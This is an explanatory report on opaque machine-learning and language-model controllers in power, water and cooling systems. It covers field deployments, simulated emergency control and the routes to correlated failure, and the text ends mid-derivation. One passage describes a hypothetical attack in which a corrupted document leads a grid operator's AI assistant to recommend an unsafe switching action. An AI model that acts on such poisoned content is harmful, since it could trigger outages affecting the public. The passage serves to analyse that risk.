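# Opaque AI controllers in critical infrastructure: resilience gains and correlated failure

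## What is an opaque AI controller?

An AI controller is a machine-learning system that chooses control actions for a physical process or recommends them to a human operator. It might help control the voltage on a power line, the water in a sewer or the temperature of a data centre. The controller is opaque when people cannot tell from its design why it chose an action, because the model is inscrutable, the vendor keeps it secret, or both. Opacity matters most in critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, transport, communications and finance whose disruption would seriously harm the public. Automatic control in these systems is decades older than machine learning, and AI controllers mostly work within arrangements that engineers built for simpler devices.

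### The control loop

A control loop can run the pump that empties a storm-water tank under a city street. A sensor measures the water level. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and computes a command. An actuator, here the pump, carries out the command. The process, here the water flowing in and out, responds, and the sensor measures the new level. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, uses the same four parts to describe operational technology, which is the computers, sensors and actuators that monitor and run physical processes. Loops repeat every few milliseconds in some plants and every few minutes in others. They can also be nested, with a slow loop supplying the set point for a fast one.

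The simplest alternative to the controller is a fixed rule that starts the pump when the water reaches an upper mark and stops it when the water falls to a lower one. The gap between the marks keeps the pump from constantly switching on and off. Anyone can read the rule and predict what the pump will do, but the pump doesn't start until the water has already risen.

A feedback controller with a variable-speed pump does better, because it can match the response to the size of the problem. The standard design is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). If $e(t)$ is the measured level minus the set point, the command is

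$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The first term responds to the present error, the second to accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants and can work out afterwards which term drove the pump. PID control is old but still very common. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of regulatory-level controllers used PID.

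Both designs react to what the sensor has already measured, whereas model predictive control also uses predictions to choose its commands. It makes these predictions with a physical model of the process, which for the tank is a set of equations for how rain becomes inflow. At every step, the controller searches for the series of pump commands that gives the best predicted result over the next half hour or so. The pump carries out only the first command, and then the controller searches again using fresh measurements. An engineer can read the equations and the objective, but nobody follows by hand the numerical search that produces the command.

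Reinforcement learning moves the search to an earlier time. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, describe its product as a policy $\pi$, a function that takes the state of the process $x_t$ and returns a control input $u_t$. Training looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost,

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi(x_t,u_t,x_{t+1})\right]$$

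where $\phi$ puts a price on things like flooding or wasted energy. The algorithm finds the policy by trying actions, on the plant or more often on a simulation of it, and adjusting towards whatever cost less. Once training is over the policy answers almost at once. It is usually a neural network, though, and its many numerical weights do not correspond to rules that anyone wrote. Nor does training bring the guarantees that control engineers expect. As Bloor and colleagues point out, standard reinforcement learning does not by itself ensure that a loop stays stable or settles exactly on its set point. A further worry is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it now meets.

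In practice, systems combine these types. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes two roles for a learned system, which can tune a PID controller or act as the control policy itself. To support the use of learning, the review cites a chemical reactor whose behaviour changed over time. Conventional PID control missed the reactor's concentration target by a wide margin, while reinforcement-learning agents tracked it quickly and accurately. The second role is more opaque, because an operator can still inspect and limit the three constants of a PID loop that a learned system tunes, whereas a neural network that drives a pump directly has nothing comparable.

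### Language-model agents

A newer kind of AI controller is built on a large language model, the sort of system behind chatbots. In an agent, the model runs in a loop with software tools: it produces a request, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) favours having trusted numerical solvers do the engineering calculations while the language model coordinates them. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) counts at least five agentic systems for power-system operation and planning. Some only advise a human operator. Others run power-flow simulations on their own, calculating how electricity would spread through the network. Running these simulations gives a system far less control over the grid than opening circuit breakers on its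 own would.

An agent can also serve as the controller, at least in simulation. In *From Rule-based to Agentic*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a real sewer network in eastern China, with seven pumps at two stations, during ten recorded storms. They compared three controllers: the network's existing rule, which starts and stops pumps at fixed tank levels; model predictive control; and a language-model agent, the only AI controller of the three. In the storm that was worst under the rule, flooding and sewer overflow totalled 207,700 cubic metres with the rule, 64,200 with the agent and 34,200 with model predictive control. Across the ten storms, the agent reduced the volume by 69.1% to 90.6% compared with the rule, and model predictive control reduced it by 78.9% to 95.3%.

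The agent did better than the rule largely because it received official weather warnings and started the pumps before the rain, which left room to spare in the tanks. The rule received no warnings, so some of the gain probably came from the extra information rather than the language model. The comparison with model predictive control is also limited, because the optimiser could not have run a real sewer as configured. Tian and colleagues gave it perfect knowledge of the water everywhere in the network and no limit on its search, which then took more than 1,000 seconds per step, although a new command was due every 600 seconds.

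Unlike a level threshold, the agent is also sensitive to how its instructions are phrased. When the team replaced the instructions with synonymous wording, flood control got better or worse, and the spread differed from storm to storm. Even the steadiest of the four language models they tried had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 4.8%.

### From field devices to the control room

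An infrastructure operator runs thousands of control loops, arranged in layers. Engineers often describe these layers with the Purdue model, which numbers them from the physical equipment upwards. The descriptions and uses below follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from CISA, the US infrastructure-security agency, and eight partner agencies.

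| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves, breakers | Source of training data |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that each regulate one process or line | Compact pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems and operators' screens | Early signs of equipment trouble |
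| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management, archives of process data | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company systems | Language models and agents, analysis of exported data |

A water company or grid operator with equipment spread over a wide area connects the lower levels through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. In an example from NIST, the control centre polls field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new set points as needed. The local controllers keep running on their own between polls. A refinery or power station, which has its equipment in one place, uses a distributed control system, in which a supervisory controller also sends set points to local controllers.

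An AI controller's level therefore affects how far its mistakes spread. A faulty model at the supervisory level can send bad set points that every pump below it will follow, whereas a faulty model in a local controller mishandles only one pump. CISA and its partners describe predictive machine learning as typical of levels 0 to 3 and language models as typical of the business levels. The sewer agent is a language model that commands pumps, so it operates well below the level typical for language models.

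### Advice or action

AI controllers at the same level can have different amounts of authority. In advisory use, the AI recommends and a person decides. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that gives control-room staff real-time recommendations to help them respond faster. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) describe GridOptions, which they call the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It presents evidence for and against several possible actions, so that the operator weighs alternatives instead of just accepting or rejecting one.

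From here on, "closed-loop control" means control in which the system's outputs act on the process without a person approving each one. Control engineers, including those at NIST, use the term more broadly for any feedback arrangement, even one whose commands wait for an operator's approval.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, draw a finer distinction between four modes. With a human "in the loop", the system cannot proceed until someone approves. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself while a supervisor watches and can override it. Full automation has no routine human role, and they reserve it for routine operation and for jobs such as millisecond load balancing, which people are too slow to do. With a human "in command", people set the goals and limits within which the AI works. Only the first mode is advisory use. The second and third are both closed-loop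 control, and either can operate under human command.

An AI system that only gives advice can in effect take control when its operator is under pressure. *SoK*, a survey of AI security in infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker corrupts a document that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action. The operator formally makes the decision but, short of time and tired of alarms, accepts the recommendation because it looks consistent with procedure.

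### Where opacity comes from

An inscrutable model is one that even its developers cannot interpret. They can inspect every weight in a neural network and still be unable to say why it started the pump at 3 a.m. Vendor secrecy is a commercial obstacle. The supplier may know exactly how the product works, and may even have built it from simple rules, but the utility that runs it cannot look inside. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and CISA and its partners warn that an uncommunicative vendor can leave an operator unaware of functions that make outside connections or alter engineering workflows. A contract can require the vendor to disclose a product's internals, but a neural network will still be inscrutable after they are disclosed.

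The complexity of the whole system adds to the opacity. A controller may be readable in isolation while its behaviour depends on sensor calibration, another company's forecasts and a recent software update. Thapa and colleagues call such dependencies the AI supply chain, which includes training data, model weights, software libraries, cloud services and update channels.

This kind of complexity predates AI. The protective relays that disconnect faulty power lines have run on ordinary software for decades. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a PSRC working-group report on relays and grid control, notes that this software keeps growing larger and more complex, and that utilities have rarely included its reliability in their studies. A relay with secret firmware is opaque to its owner even if it uses no machine learning. The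 working group does see a difference of degree between conventional relays and learned methods. Relays built on physical models fail "predictably", in its word, and engineers find those failures easier to understand and correct, while learned methods tend to do badly on fault patterns missing from their training data.

### How infrastructure fails, and how it copes

Resilience is the ability to withstand a disturbance, keep essential service going and recover. A water system can be resilient even if it often loses pumps, as long as the taps keep running and the pumps come back. Resilience traditionally comes from redundancy, which means having spare equipment, such as a second pump or a backup control centre, that takes over when something breaks. Power grids have a strict version called the N-1 rule. If any one of the N elements in service is lost, whether a line, a transformer or a generator,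 the rest of the system must remain stable and within its limits. Two parallel lines that each run at 80% of capacity break the rule because neither could carry the load of both.

Redundancy works best when failures are independent. If each of two pumps is out of action one day in a hundred for unrelated reasons, both are out together about one day in ten thousand. Correlated failure means that units fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. It can result from common-cause failure, where one cause, such as a design flaw or a bad update, disables several units. Grid planners already allow for some physical cases, such as the loss of two circuits that hang from the same towers.

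In a cascading failure, by contrast, each part that fails puts more stress on the others. In a NIST example that involves no AI, a utility loses the microwave link that its SCADA system uses to monitor and control equipment, a large generating unit goes offline, and a substation loses power. The resulting imbalance trips other parts of the grid, and the blackout reaches water plants and pipelines that run on the grid's electricity. The two mechanisms can combine when a common cause knocks out several units at once and starts a cascade.

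Redundancy works for pumps because they wear out at different times, but two copies of a program contain the same mistake and will make it whenever they receive the same input. PSRC states that redundancy cannot improve software reliability if the components are identical. This applies to conventional code as much as to neural networks. AI systems can have further dependencies in common, and Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromise anywhere in the AI supply chain can create a common risk for otherwise unconnected organisations. A model that controls a single pump is a small hazard unless the vendor has installed the same model at every pumping station in the country. The N-1 rule counts lines and generators, so there is no obvious way to include a shared software flaw in it.

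Operators therefore need to know whether controllers fail together, as well as how often each one fails. PSRC calculates that a learned protection scheme with a 99.9% success rate on one network would still produce dozens of errors a day across a major grid. Many of those errors might cause only local problems if they were scattered over a continent, but they could cause a blackout if they happened in the same minute. In a hypothetical example, a hundred pumping stations have old controllers that each fail one day in a hundred, independently. New AI controllers fail only one day in a thousand, but all on the same day. The average number of failures drops tenfold, but a day with no working station, which was practically impossible before, now comes about once every three years. Failures of real controllers would be somewhere between fully independent and fully simultaneous. The question is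 whether controllers that fail less often may also fail together more often, and by enough to outweigh the gain.

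## Where are AI controllers in use, and what have they improved?

Grid operators use AI mainly for forecasts and advice. AI controllers have had more autonomy in data-centre cooling and chemical processing, where the reported gains are mostly in energy use. The largest reported gains in resilience come from using AI controllers to protect a grid in an emergency. This use has had the least field testing, and the evidence for it comes almost entirely from simulation.

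Closed-loop controllers differ in how much they can do by themselves. With most, separate software checks their commands, engineers restrict them to a narrow range, or an operator can switch them off. Some automation handles a whole event with no routine human role, but on power grids the clearest examples are conventional programs rather than AI.

### Forecasts and advice on the grid

ERCOT's August 2025 white paper describes two internal machine-learning projects, neither of which controls equipment. One forecasts how much charge the batteries on the Texas grid will hold, and how much power large flexible customers will draw, from two hours to a week ahead. The other, then in development, looks for errors in the data behind market prices. Under the existing rule-based check, some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT's newer work with MIT applies machine learning to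 interconnection planning, the studies that determine how new power stations and large customers can join the grid (Walton, 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*).

PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, has dropped several AI projects. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that forecast power exchanges with some neighbouring grids very well. PJM abandoned it because volunteers had built it alongside their normal jobs and nobody had time to maintain it. A second tool flagged unusual bids in a financial market, but staff had no procedure for acting on the flags. A third read outage tickets to spot when new equipment was about to go live, but each company's text needed so much separate preparation that PJM left the job to people. These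 obstacles were largely organisational, so slow adoption at PJM is weak evidence about how accurate the models were.

One PJM project came close to emergency control because it dealt with load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers to save the rest of the grid. During a violent windstorm in 2022, PJM told the utility American Electric Power to shed load in advance because of the risk of cascading outages. Sixteen transmission outages had already happened and PJM had to guard against ten further possible failures, but its tools and procedures suit one failure and one overloaded element at a time. PJM staff later devised a method that calculates how much load to cut when several limits are involved at once. A clustering algorithm, the machine-learning part, then proposes alternative groups of local power lines to disconnect. The method passed its tests, but PJM staff concluded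 in internal discussion that an operator would still have to verify each plan before sending it out, which would make the method advisory.

PJM has also faced distribution shift. Weekday peak demand in its area fell by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020, when coronavirus restrictions changed daily life. Walter and colleagues warn that a model may decline so gradually that it is unclear when staff should retrain it or return to a backup.

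Projects reported in 2026 are more ambitious, though AI mostly keeps the same advisory role. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) presents an AI agent that runs studies across a control room's separate programs and briefs the operator on the results. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools that would support operators in real time. In October 2026, PJM held its first GridAdvance Summit, with the theme of applying AI to its own work. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) reports that a PJM board member urged the industry towards "responsible optimism".

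Utilities are less sure that they can account for what these systems do. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists setting maintenance priorities and forecasting demand among current uses, and reports that uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back wider deployment. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, New York audited its utilities' use of AI and found that their growing dependence on it is a risk.

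China's power industry is giving AI a larger role in operations. Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) describes a platform that a hydropower company launched in July 2026 for a 10-gigawatt complex of dams, wind farms and solar plants in Sichuan. The platform covers forecasting, dispatch (deciding which plants generate and how much), monitoring and market trading. The company reports that planning work that used to take one to two hours now takes about ten minutes, and that forecasts of water flowing into the reservoirs are around 5% more accurate. These gains improve the information behind dispatch decisions, but they don't show how much dispatch happens without a person's approval.

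### Closed-loop control in the field

The best-known closed-loop deployment began as an advisory system. In 2016 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind reported that machine-learning recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by up to 40%. Two years later Google let the system act directly. Every five minutes it chose new cooling settings, which the data centre's local control system checked against limits set by the operators. Operators could also turn off AI control at any time. DeepMind reported that savings grew from about 12% to about 30% over nine months, measured against the site's past performance. In 2022 it reported savings of about 9% and 13% in later trials at two commercial sites, so the data-centre figure may not carry over to other buildings.

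A longer continuous run took place at a chemical plant in early 2022, when the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller operate part of a distillation column for 35 days. The controller had to keep the liquid level and product quality within bounds while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional PID control had not achieved this, so workers had previously adjusted the valves by hand. The plant later adopted the controller permanently, and Yokogawa reported about 40% less steam use than under manual operation. In 2025 Yokogawa announced that several of its AI controllers had begun operating at a Saudi gas plant.

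These controllers made substantial savings in real plants, and holding a difficult process steady for 35 days is an achievement. But the energy figures measure efficiency and don't show how a controller handles faults. A controller could use less steam in ordinary weather and still do worse than a human operator when a pump fails. Yokogawa also compared AI control with manual control of a process that PID handled badly, so the comparison doesn't show how much a well-designed predictive controller could have saved.

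The most detailed record from a grid control centre comes from Jiangsu province in eastern China. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a learned voltage controller that the team installed there in November 2019. The controller covered the high-voltage network around the city of Zhangjiagang, with 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators at five power plants. Every five minutes it received a new snapshot of the network and proposed voltage set points for the generators.

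Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the team collected 7,249 snapshots, of which 1,019 had a voltage outside the permitted range. The controller's settings fully corrected 1,014 of these and improved the other five. They also reduced transmission losses by an average of 3.6% from the level before the controller acted.

The snapshots were real, but the team calculated the effect of each action with power-flow software instead of observing it on the grid. The agent also trained on data from the same weeks, with updates twice a week. The team duplicated and shuffled the snapshots before dividing them into training and test sets, so many test snapshots must also have appeared in training. The results show that the controller could handle conditions like those it had seen, which is valuable for routine voltage control, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar disturbance.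 When Diao and colleagues wrote, a closed-loop pilot was under way in which the AI would switch voltage-regulating equipment in one small zone.

AI can also control virtual power plants, which are software systems that coordinate many small resources, such as the batteries of parked cars, so that a grid can use them much like a power station. China's virtual power plants had 20.4 gigawatts of adjustable capacity at the end of June 2026, Xinhua reports, although that figure does not separate AI control from simpler methods. At one charging station in Chengdu, drivers can sell electricity back at peak hours. A State Grid supervisor there said that once such resources join a virtual power plant, AI will schedule the charging and discharging within the driving range and battery level that each user sets. Thousands of cars on one schedule would be enough to affect the grid.

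China's "self-healing" power networks may not be controlled by AI. On 6 September 2026, a fault struck a 10-kilovolt line in Shaoxing, Zhejiang province, and a switch jammed when software at the control centre tried to isolate the fault remotely. Earlier versions of the software would have stopped and waited for a person. This one widened the isolated area until it had cut off the fault, then completed the remaining steps, according to the State Grid news report *开关拒动仍能自动隔离 浙江配网“自愈”能力再升级* (朱 and 钱, 2026). The software can also try other backup connections in order of priority if the preferred one fails. The report calls the system intelligent but mentions no learned model, and fixed rules could do everything it describes.

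中华网's *47秒“自愈”！国网克州供电公司配网故障处置迈入全自动时代* (2026) reports that in a staged test in Xinjiang, software took 47 seconds to find a simulated fault, isolate it and restore power to the unaffected customers, compared with an average of about an hour by hand. The article is promotional, and the utility had found and corrected 12 problems in its data, devices and settings before the test. The article also describes no learned controller. Even so, the two Chinese cases are closer to direct evidence of faster recovery than anything in the field records of AI controllers, and the improvement appears to come from conventional automation.

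| System | Does it learn from data? | Authority | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's forecasts | Yes | Advisory | In use; no control of equipment |
| PJM's load-shedding method | In part | Advisory, if adopted | Tests only |
| Sichuan hydropower platform | Yes | Unclear for dispatch | Faster planning in the field |
| Jiangsu voltage controller | Yes | Proposed settings, then a small closed-loop pilot | Live data, calculated results |
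| Google's cooling control | Yes | Closed loop with limits | Field energy savings |
| Yokogawa's distillation control | Yes | Closed loop within the plant's control system | 35-day field run, then adoption |
| Chengdu car charging | Yes | Planned: closed loop within users' limits | No results yet for AI scheduling |
| Zhejiang self-healing network | None described | No routine human role | One real fault |

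Robotaxis are the most visible closed-loop AI in transport, and many of them stopped during a blackout in San Francisco. In water, the strongest figures are for the language-model sewer agent, which has run only in simulation.

### How a learned policy can protect a grid

When lightning short-circuits a transmission line on a hot afternoon, protective relays disconnect the line in a fraction of a second. The voltage nearby may still stay low, because electric motors, such as those in air conditioners, stall during the dip and then draw a heavy current. *Scalable Voltage Control using Structure-Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that this condition can last several seconds and lead to outages over a wide area.

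One standard defence against voltage collapse is to shed load when the voltage crosses preset thresholds. This rule is quick and easy to understand, but because engineers choose the thresholds in advance, it can disconnect more customers than necessary in a mild case and too few in a severe one. An optimiser could in principle find the smallest sufficient cut for the actual fault, but it would have to solve equations for the whole network while the voltage was collapsing. Even in less urgent conditions, ERCOT limits the scope of its real-time optimisation studies because the calculations take so long.

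A learned policy moves most of that computation to the weeks before the fault. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) sets out the procedure for voltage and line-flow control:

1. Engineers collect snapshots of the real grid, taken every five minutes, with the state of its lines, generators and loads.
2. They choose the goals and limits. Voltage, for example, might have to stay between 0.97 and 1.07 times its nominal value.
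3. A simulator loads one snapshot and the policy proposes an action, such as new generator voltages. Power-flow software calculates the result, and a reward function turns it into a score.
4. The policy tries again from the new state until it meets the goal, runs out of attempts or produces a case that the software cannot solve. The training algorithm then adjusts the neural network's weights and moves on to another snapshot.
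5. The best policy goes to the control centre, where it continues to receive updates. Power-flow software checks each proposed action against the current state of the grid before anyone implements it.

For emergency control, the simulator must also apply faults and reproduce what happens in the seconds after them. The policy then learns which loads to disconnect, and how much, by training on many combinations of faults and operating conditions.

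Both this procedure and the Jiangsu controller use an algorithm called soft actor–critic. It looks for the policy

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_t,a_t)+\alpha H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The second term, $H$, is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its choices are. It keeps the policy from settling too early on the first action that works, and the number $\alpha$ sets how much this variety counts.

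Everything that the engineers want has to go into the reward. In Jiangsu it was

$$R=\begin{cases}-\dfrac{\Delta P_{\text{overflow}}}{10}-\dfrac{\Delta V_{\text{violation}}}{100} & \text{if any voltage or line limit is broken}\\[2mm] 50-1000\,\Delta P_{\text{loss}} & \text{if limits hold and losses fall}\\[1mm] -100 & \text{if limits hold and losses rise by 2\% or more}\\[1mm] -1-50\,\Delta P_{\text{loss}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

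Here $\Delta P_{\text{overflow}}$ and $\Delta V_{\text{violation}}$ measure how far lines and voltages are outside their limits, and $\Delta P_{\text{loss}}$ is the change in transmission losses. The policy gets large positive scores only when every limit holds, so training pushes it to clear violations. But a very slight overload subtracts only a fraction of a point, while a 2% rise in losses subtracts 100. Few grid operators would consider the rise in losses worse. An engineer who reads the formula can notice this and change it.

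Once trained, the Jiangsu controller chose an action in less than 20 milliseconds. That speed had little practical use there, because new snapshots arrived only every five minutes and an ordinary optimiser might well have finished in time. It would matter a great deal in the seconds after a short circuit, if measurements and commands travelled equally fast.

### Results on simulated grids

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has worked on learned emergency control since 2019. In early simulations, this control reduced the number of customers affected in an emergency by 20% to 65%, according to PNNL (2019). *Towards Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems* (Huang, Huang et al., 2024) describes the largest test, which used a synthetic model of the Texas grid with more than 3,000 buses, the nodes where lines, generators and loads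 meet. Across 56,000 scenarios, the method shed 26% less load on average, and outperformed existing rule-based control in 99.7% of cases.

This is the best quantitative case that an AI controller can improve resilience. Load shed is a direct measure of harm to customers, the baseline is a method that grids use, and the number of scenarios is large. In the remaining 0.3% of scenarios, about 170, the learned method did no better than the rule. An operator would want to know how bad those were, because a policy that saves a little load in most emergencies but occasionally allows a collapse could be worse overall than the rule. The test also used an artificial grid, and real disturbances may be unlike any that the designers simulated.

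PNNL also tried its method on models and data from PacifiCorp, a utility in the western United States. *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023) reports improvements of about 20% in response time and 70% in the amount of generation tripped, compared with current industrial practice. It also states that the technology can shorten emergency action "from minutes to seconds", which would be a reduction of far more than 20%. The larger claim probably uses human operators as its baseline, and the 20% figure existing automatic schemes. If so, the 20% figure is the relevant one for a grid that already has automatic protection. PNNL also built a hybrid that switches between learned and rule-based control, and tested it on a 20,000-bus model.

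An AI controller that corrects a grid's frequency can still leave power lines overloaded. When a large power station fails, demand exceeds supply and the grid's frequency falls, so other generators must quickly produce more. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents to manage this on operating data from the East China Grid. Three of the agents corrected the frequency in every case, in under 20 milliseconds, but left lines overloaded in 68, 86 and 16 cases. An overloaded line can trip and start a cascading failure, so an agent of this kind could cause a new emergency while correcting the frequency.

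A controller can also score well because the test is easy. An early experiment called GridMind trained an agent to correct voltages on a standard 14-bus network, and by the end of training the agent consistently earned high rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) examined what the agent had learned and found two fixed sets of generator voltages that worked for every scenario. Comparing the agent with no control would not have shown that fixed settings were enough, so a simple rule is a better baseline.

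Public contests and benchmarks have made the tests harder. In the Learning to Run a Power Network contests, which the French transmission operator RTE launched, an agent has to keep a simulated grid running as demand changes and lines go out of service. It can adjust generators or change how lines connect inside substations, which reroutes power without new construction. The contests showed that learned agents could handle long sequences of such decisions. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark that researchers built with RTE and other grid operators, added real operating rules and safety constraints. On this benchmark, existing reinforcement-learning methods struggled with hard physical limits, uncertainty and distant goals.

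Those tests mostly assume one agent with a view of the whole grid, whereas real grids have many operators, each responsible for a part. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which several agents control different substations and generators. This is more realistic, and it raises the question of whether agents that each do well locally will help or hinder one another during a disturbance, which cannot be judged from a single-agent score.

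### The case for adoption

Supporters of AI control point to changes in the grid. Wind and solar power, whose output varies with the weather, is replacing power stations that operators could turn up or down. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites projections that energy consumption in the Netherlands will grow by 30% between 2024 and 2033, while the share of controllable sources falls by about 40%. According to the survey, continuing to reconfigure the network by hand may reduce security or raise costs considerably. A learned agent could search through far more switching options than a person can. ERCOT, which coordinates about 1,250 generating units, similarly considers forecasting methods built on historical data and linear models too crude for the patterns of a modern grid.

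The other argument for automation is the difficulty of control-room operators' work. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, point out that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or even thousands of alarms. Operators must find the cause while carrying out several linked tasks with different deadlines. Routine work also leads to errors, because boredom lowers attention. Some critical tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a whole career, yet must always be ready to. CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, set up a working group on machine learning in grid operation, and its concerns included data overload and the growing mental load on operators. PNNL (2024) hopes that machine learning can become a "trusted partner" for operators.

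Control-room staff have traditionally been wary of new tools. According to Cassiadoro and colleagues, for staff to accept a tool, it must address a real problem, be accurate, resolve the problem without ambiguity, present its message clearly, be available around the clock and let staff take manual control if it malfunctions. ERCOT says the adoption of machine learning has also been slow because it is hard to interpret, data are scattered, trained staff are in short supply and security standards restrict the use of cloud computing.

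Operator overload is a good argument for software that sorts alarms, runs studies and proposes options, but a weaker one for closed-loop control. In emergencies that unfold over seconds, the usual alternative to an AI controller is an automatic relay or load-shedding rule, which doesn't tire or lose track of alarms. Closed-loop AI is therefore justified only if it sheds less load or prevents more outages than the existing automation, and PNNL's simulations suggest it could.

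Using many AI controllers instead of one may also make infrastructure more resilient. In *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, Ding and Pournaras (2026) argue that a central controller can bring down a whole system if it fails, whereas local controllers that learn from their own surroundings can carry on. In their example, a separate AI controller runs the traffic lights at each intersection in a road network. If one controller fails, those nearby still detect their own queues and keep adapting. This is a theoretical argument rather than a field result. Ding and Pournaras also acknowledge that an intersection that clears its own queue as fast as possible may only move the congestion downstream, and that a controller with only local data has trouble determining whether it caused a jam.

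Such controllers can coordinate by sharing what they have learned. In one method that Ding and Pournaras describe, each controller averages its neural network's weights with those of its neighbours. A useful response to a disturbance could then spread across a city without a central computer. The averaging would also make the controllers more alike, so a mistake could spread in the same way.

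## Why might many AI controllers fail at the same time?

Similar controllers tend to make the same mistakes. Very different controllers can still fail together if they depend on the same update server or weather forecast, and controllers that all work properly can cause trouble by acting at the same moment. Most measurements of how often separately built systems fail together come from conventional software and, since 2025, from language models. These measurements are good evidence that the problem exists, but weaker evidence of how large it is among controllers of pumps and power lines.

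### Four routes to a shared failure

The simplest reason is that the controllers share a model, training set or simulator. Suppose a manufacturer sells the same trained voltage controller to forty utilities, and its neural network gives a bad command whenever low demand coincides with very high solar output. A bright spring Sunday could create those conditions across a whole country, and every substation experiencing them would get the bad command from its controller. Separately trained controllers can also share a flaw if they learned from the same simulator. Load-shedding policies, for example, learn from simulated faults, so they depend on how the simulator represents stalled air-conditioner motors. If a widely used simulator made the motors recover too quickly, every policy trained on it would tend to disconnect too little load. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar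 dependence on general-purpose models, a few of which underpin applications in healthcare, finance and other sectors, so a fault in one can affect every application built on it.

A shared update or cloud service can disable controllers that have worked well for years. For example, an update might contain a model that expects water levels in metres when the sensors report centimetres, and it could reach all of a company's pumping stations in one night. Unlike a hidden flaw in a shared model, which does harm only where the triggering conditions occur, a bad update can take effect everywhere at once in ordinary weather. Updates to conventional software have already done this. Similarly, if pump controllers in several towns send their readings to a cloud service in one data centre and wait for commands, an outage there leaves them all without commands, even if the towns share no pipes or power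 lines. Thapa and colleagues point out that a model of only the physical connections between infrastructures will leave out such dependencies.

Controllers can also fail together because they receive the same wrong input. Suppose every city in a river basin ran an agent like the simulated sewer controller, which relied on official storm warnings. One missed warning would leave all their tanks too full on the same night, even though each agent was working as designed. On a power grid, a forecast of strong evening wind could lead battery controllers across a region to sell their charge in the afternoon. If the wind never came, the batteries would all be empty at the same time.

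Using several forecasts helps only if they go wrong on different days. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The questions were not about the next day's wind. Some of the correlation is also unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if their methods have no flaw in common. But an operator whose batteries are empty because of a forecast error has the same problem whether or not the error was avoidable.

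Finally, similar controllers can cause a disturbance together even when each one works properly and has correct information, because they react alike to the same signal. Suppose 100,000 parked cars can each charge at 7 kilowatts, and the scheduling software in every car has learned to start charging when the electricity price falls below a certain level. When the price crosses that level, demand jumps by 700 megawatts, about as much as a large generating unit produces. The jump may push the price up again, causing all the cars to stop charging.

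A small model shows how the number of controllers matters. Let $x_t$ be a grid's power shortage at step $t$, and let $N$ batteries each respond to the latest published figure by adding a fraction $k$ of the shortage to their output. At the next step the shortage is

$$x_{t+1}=(1-Nk)\,x_t$$

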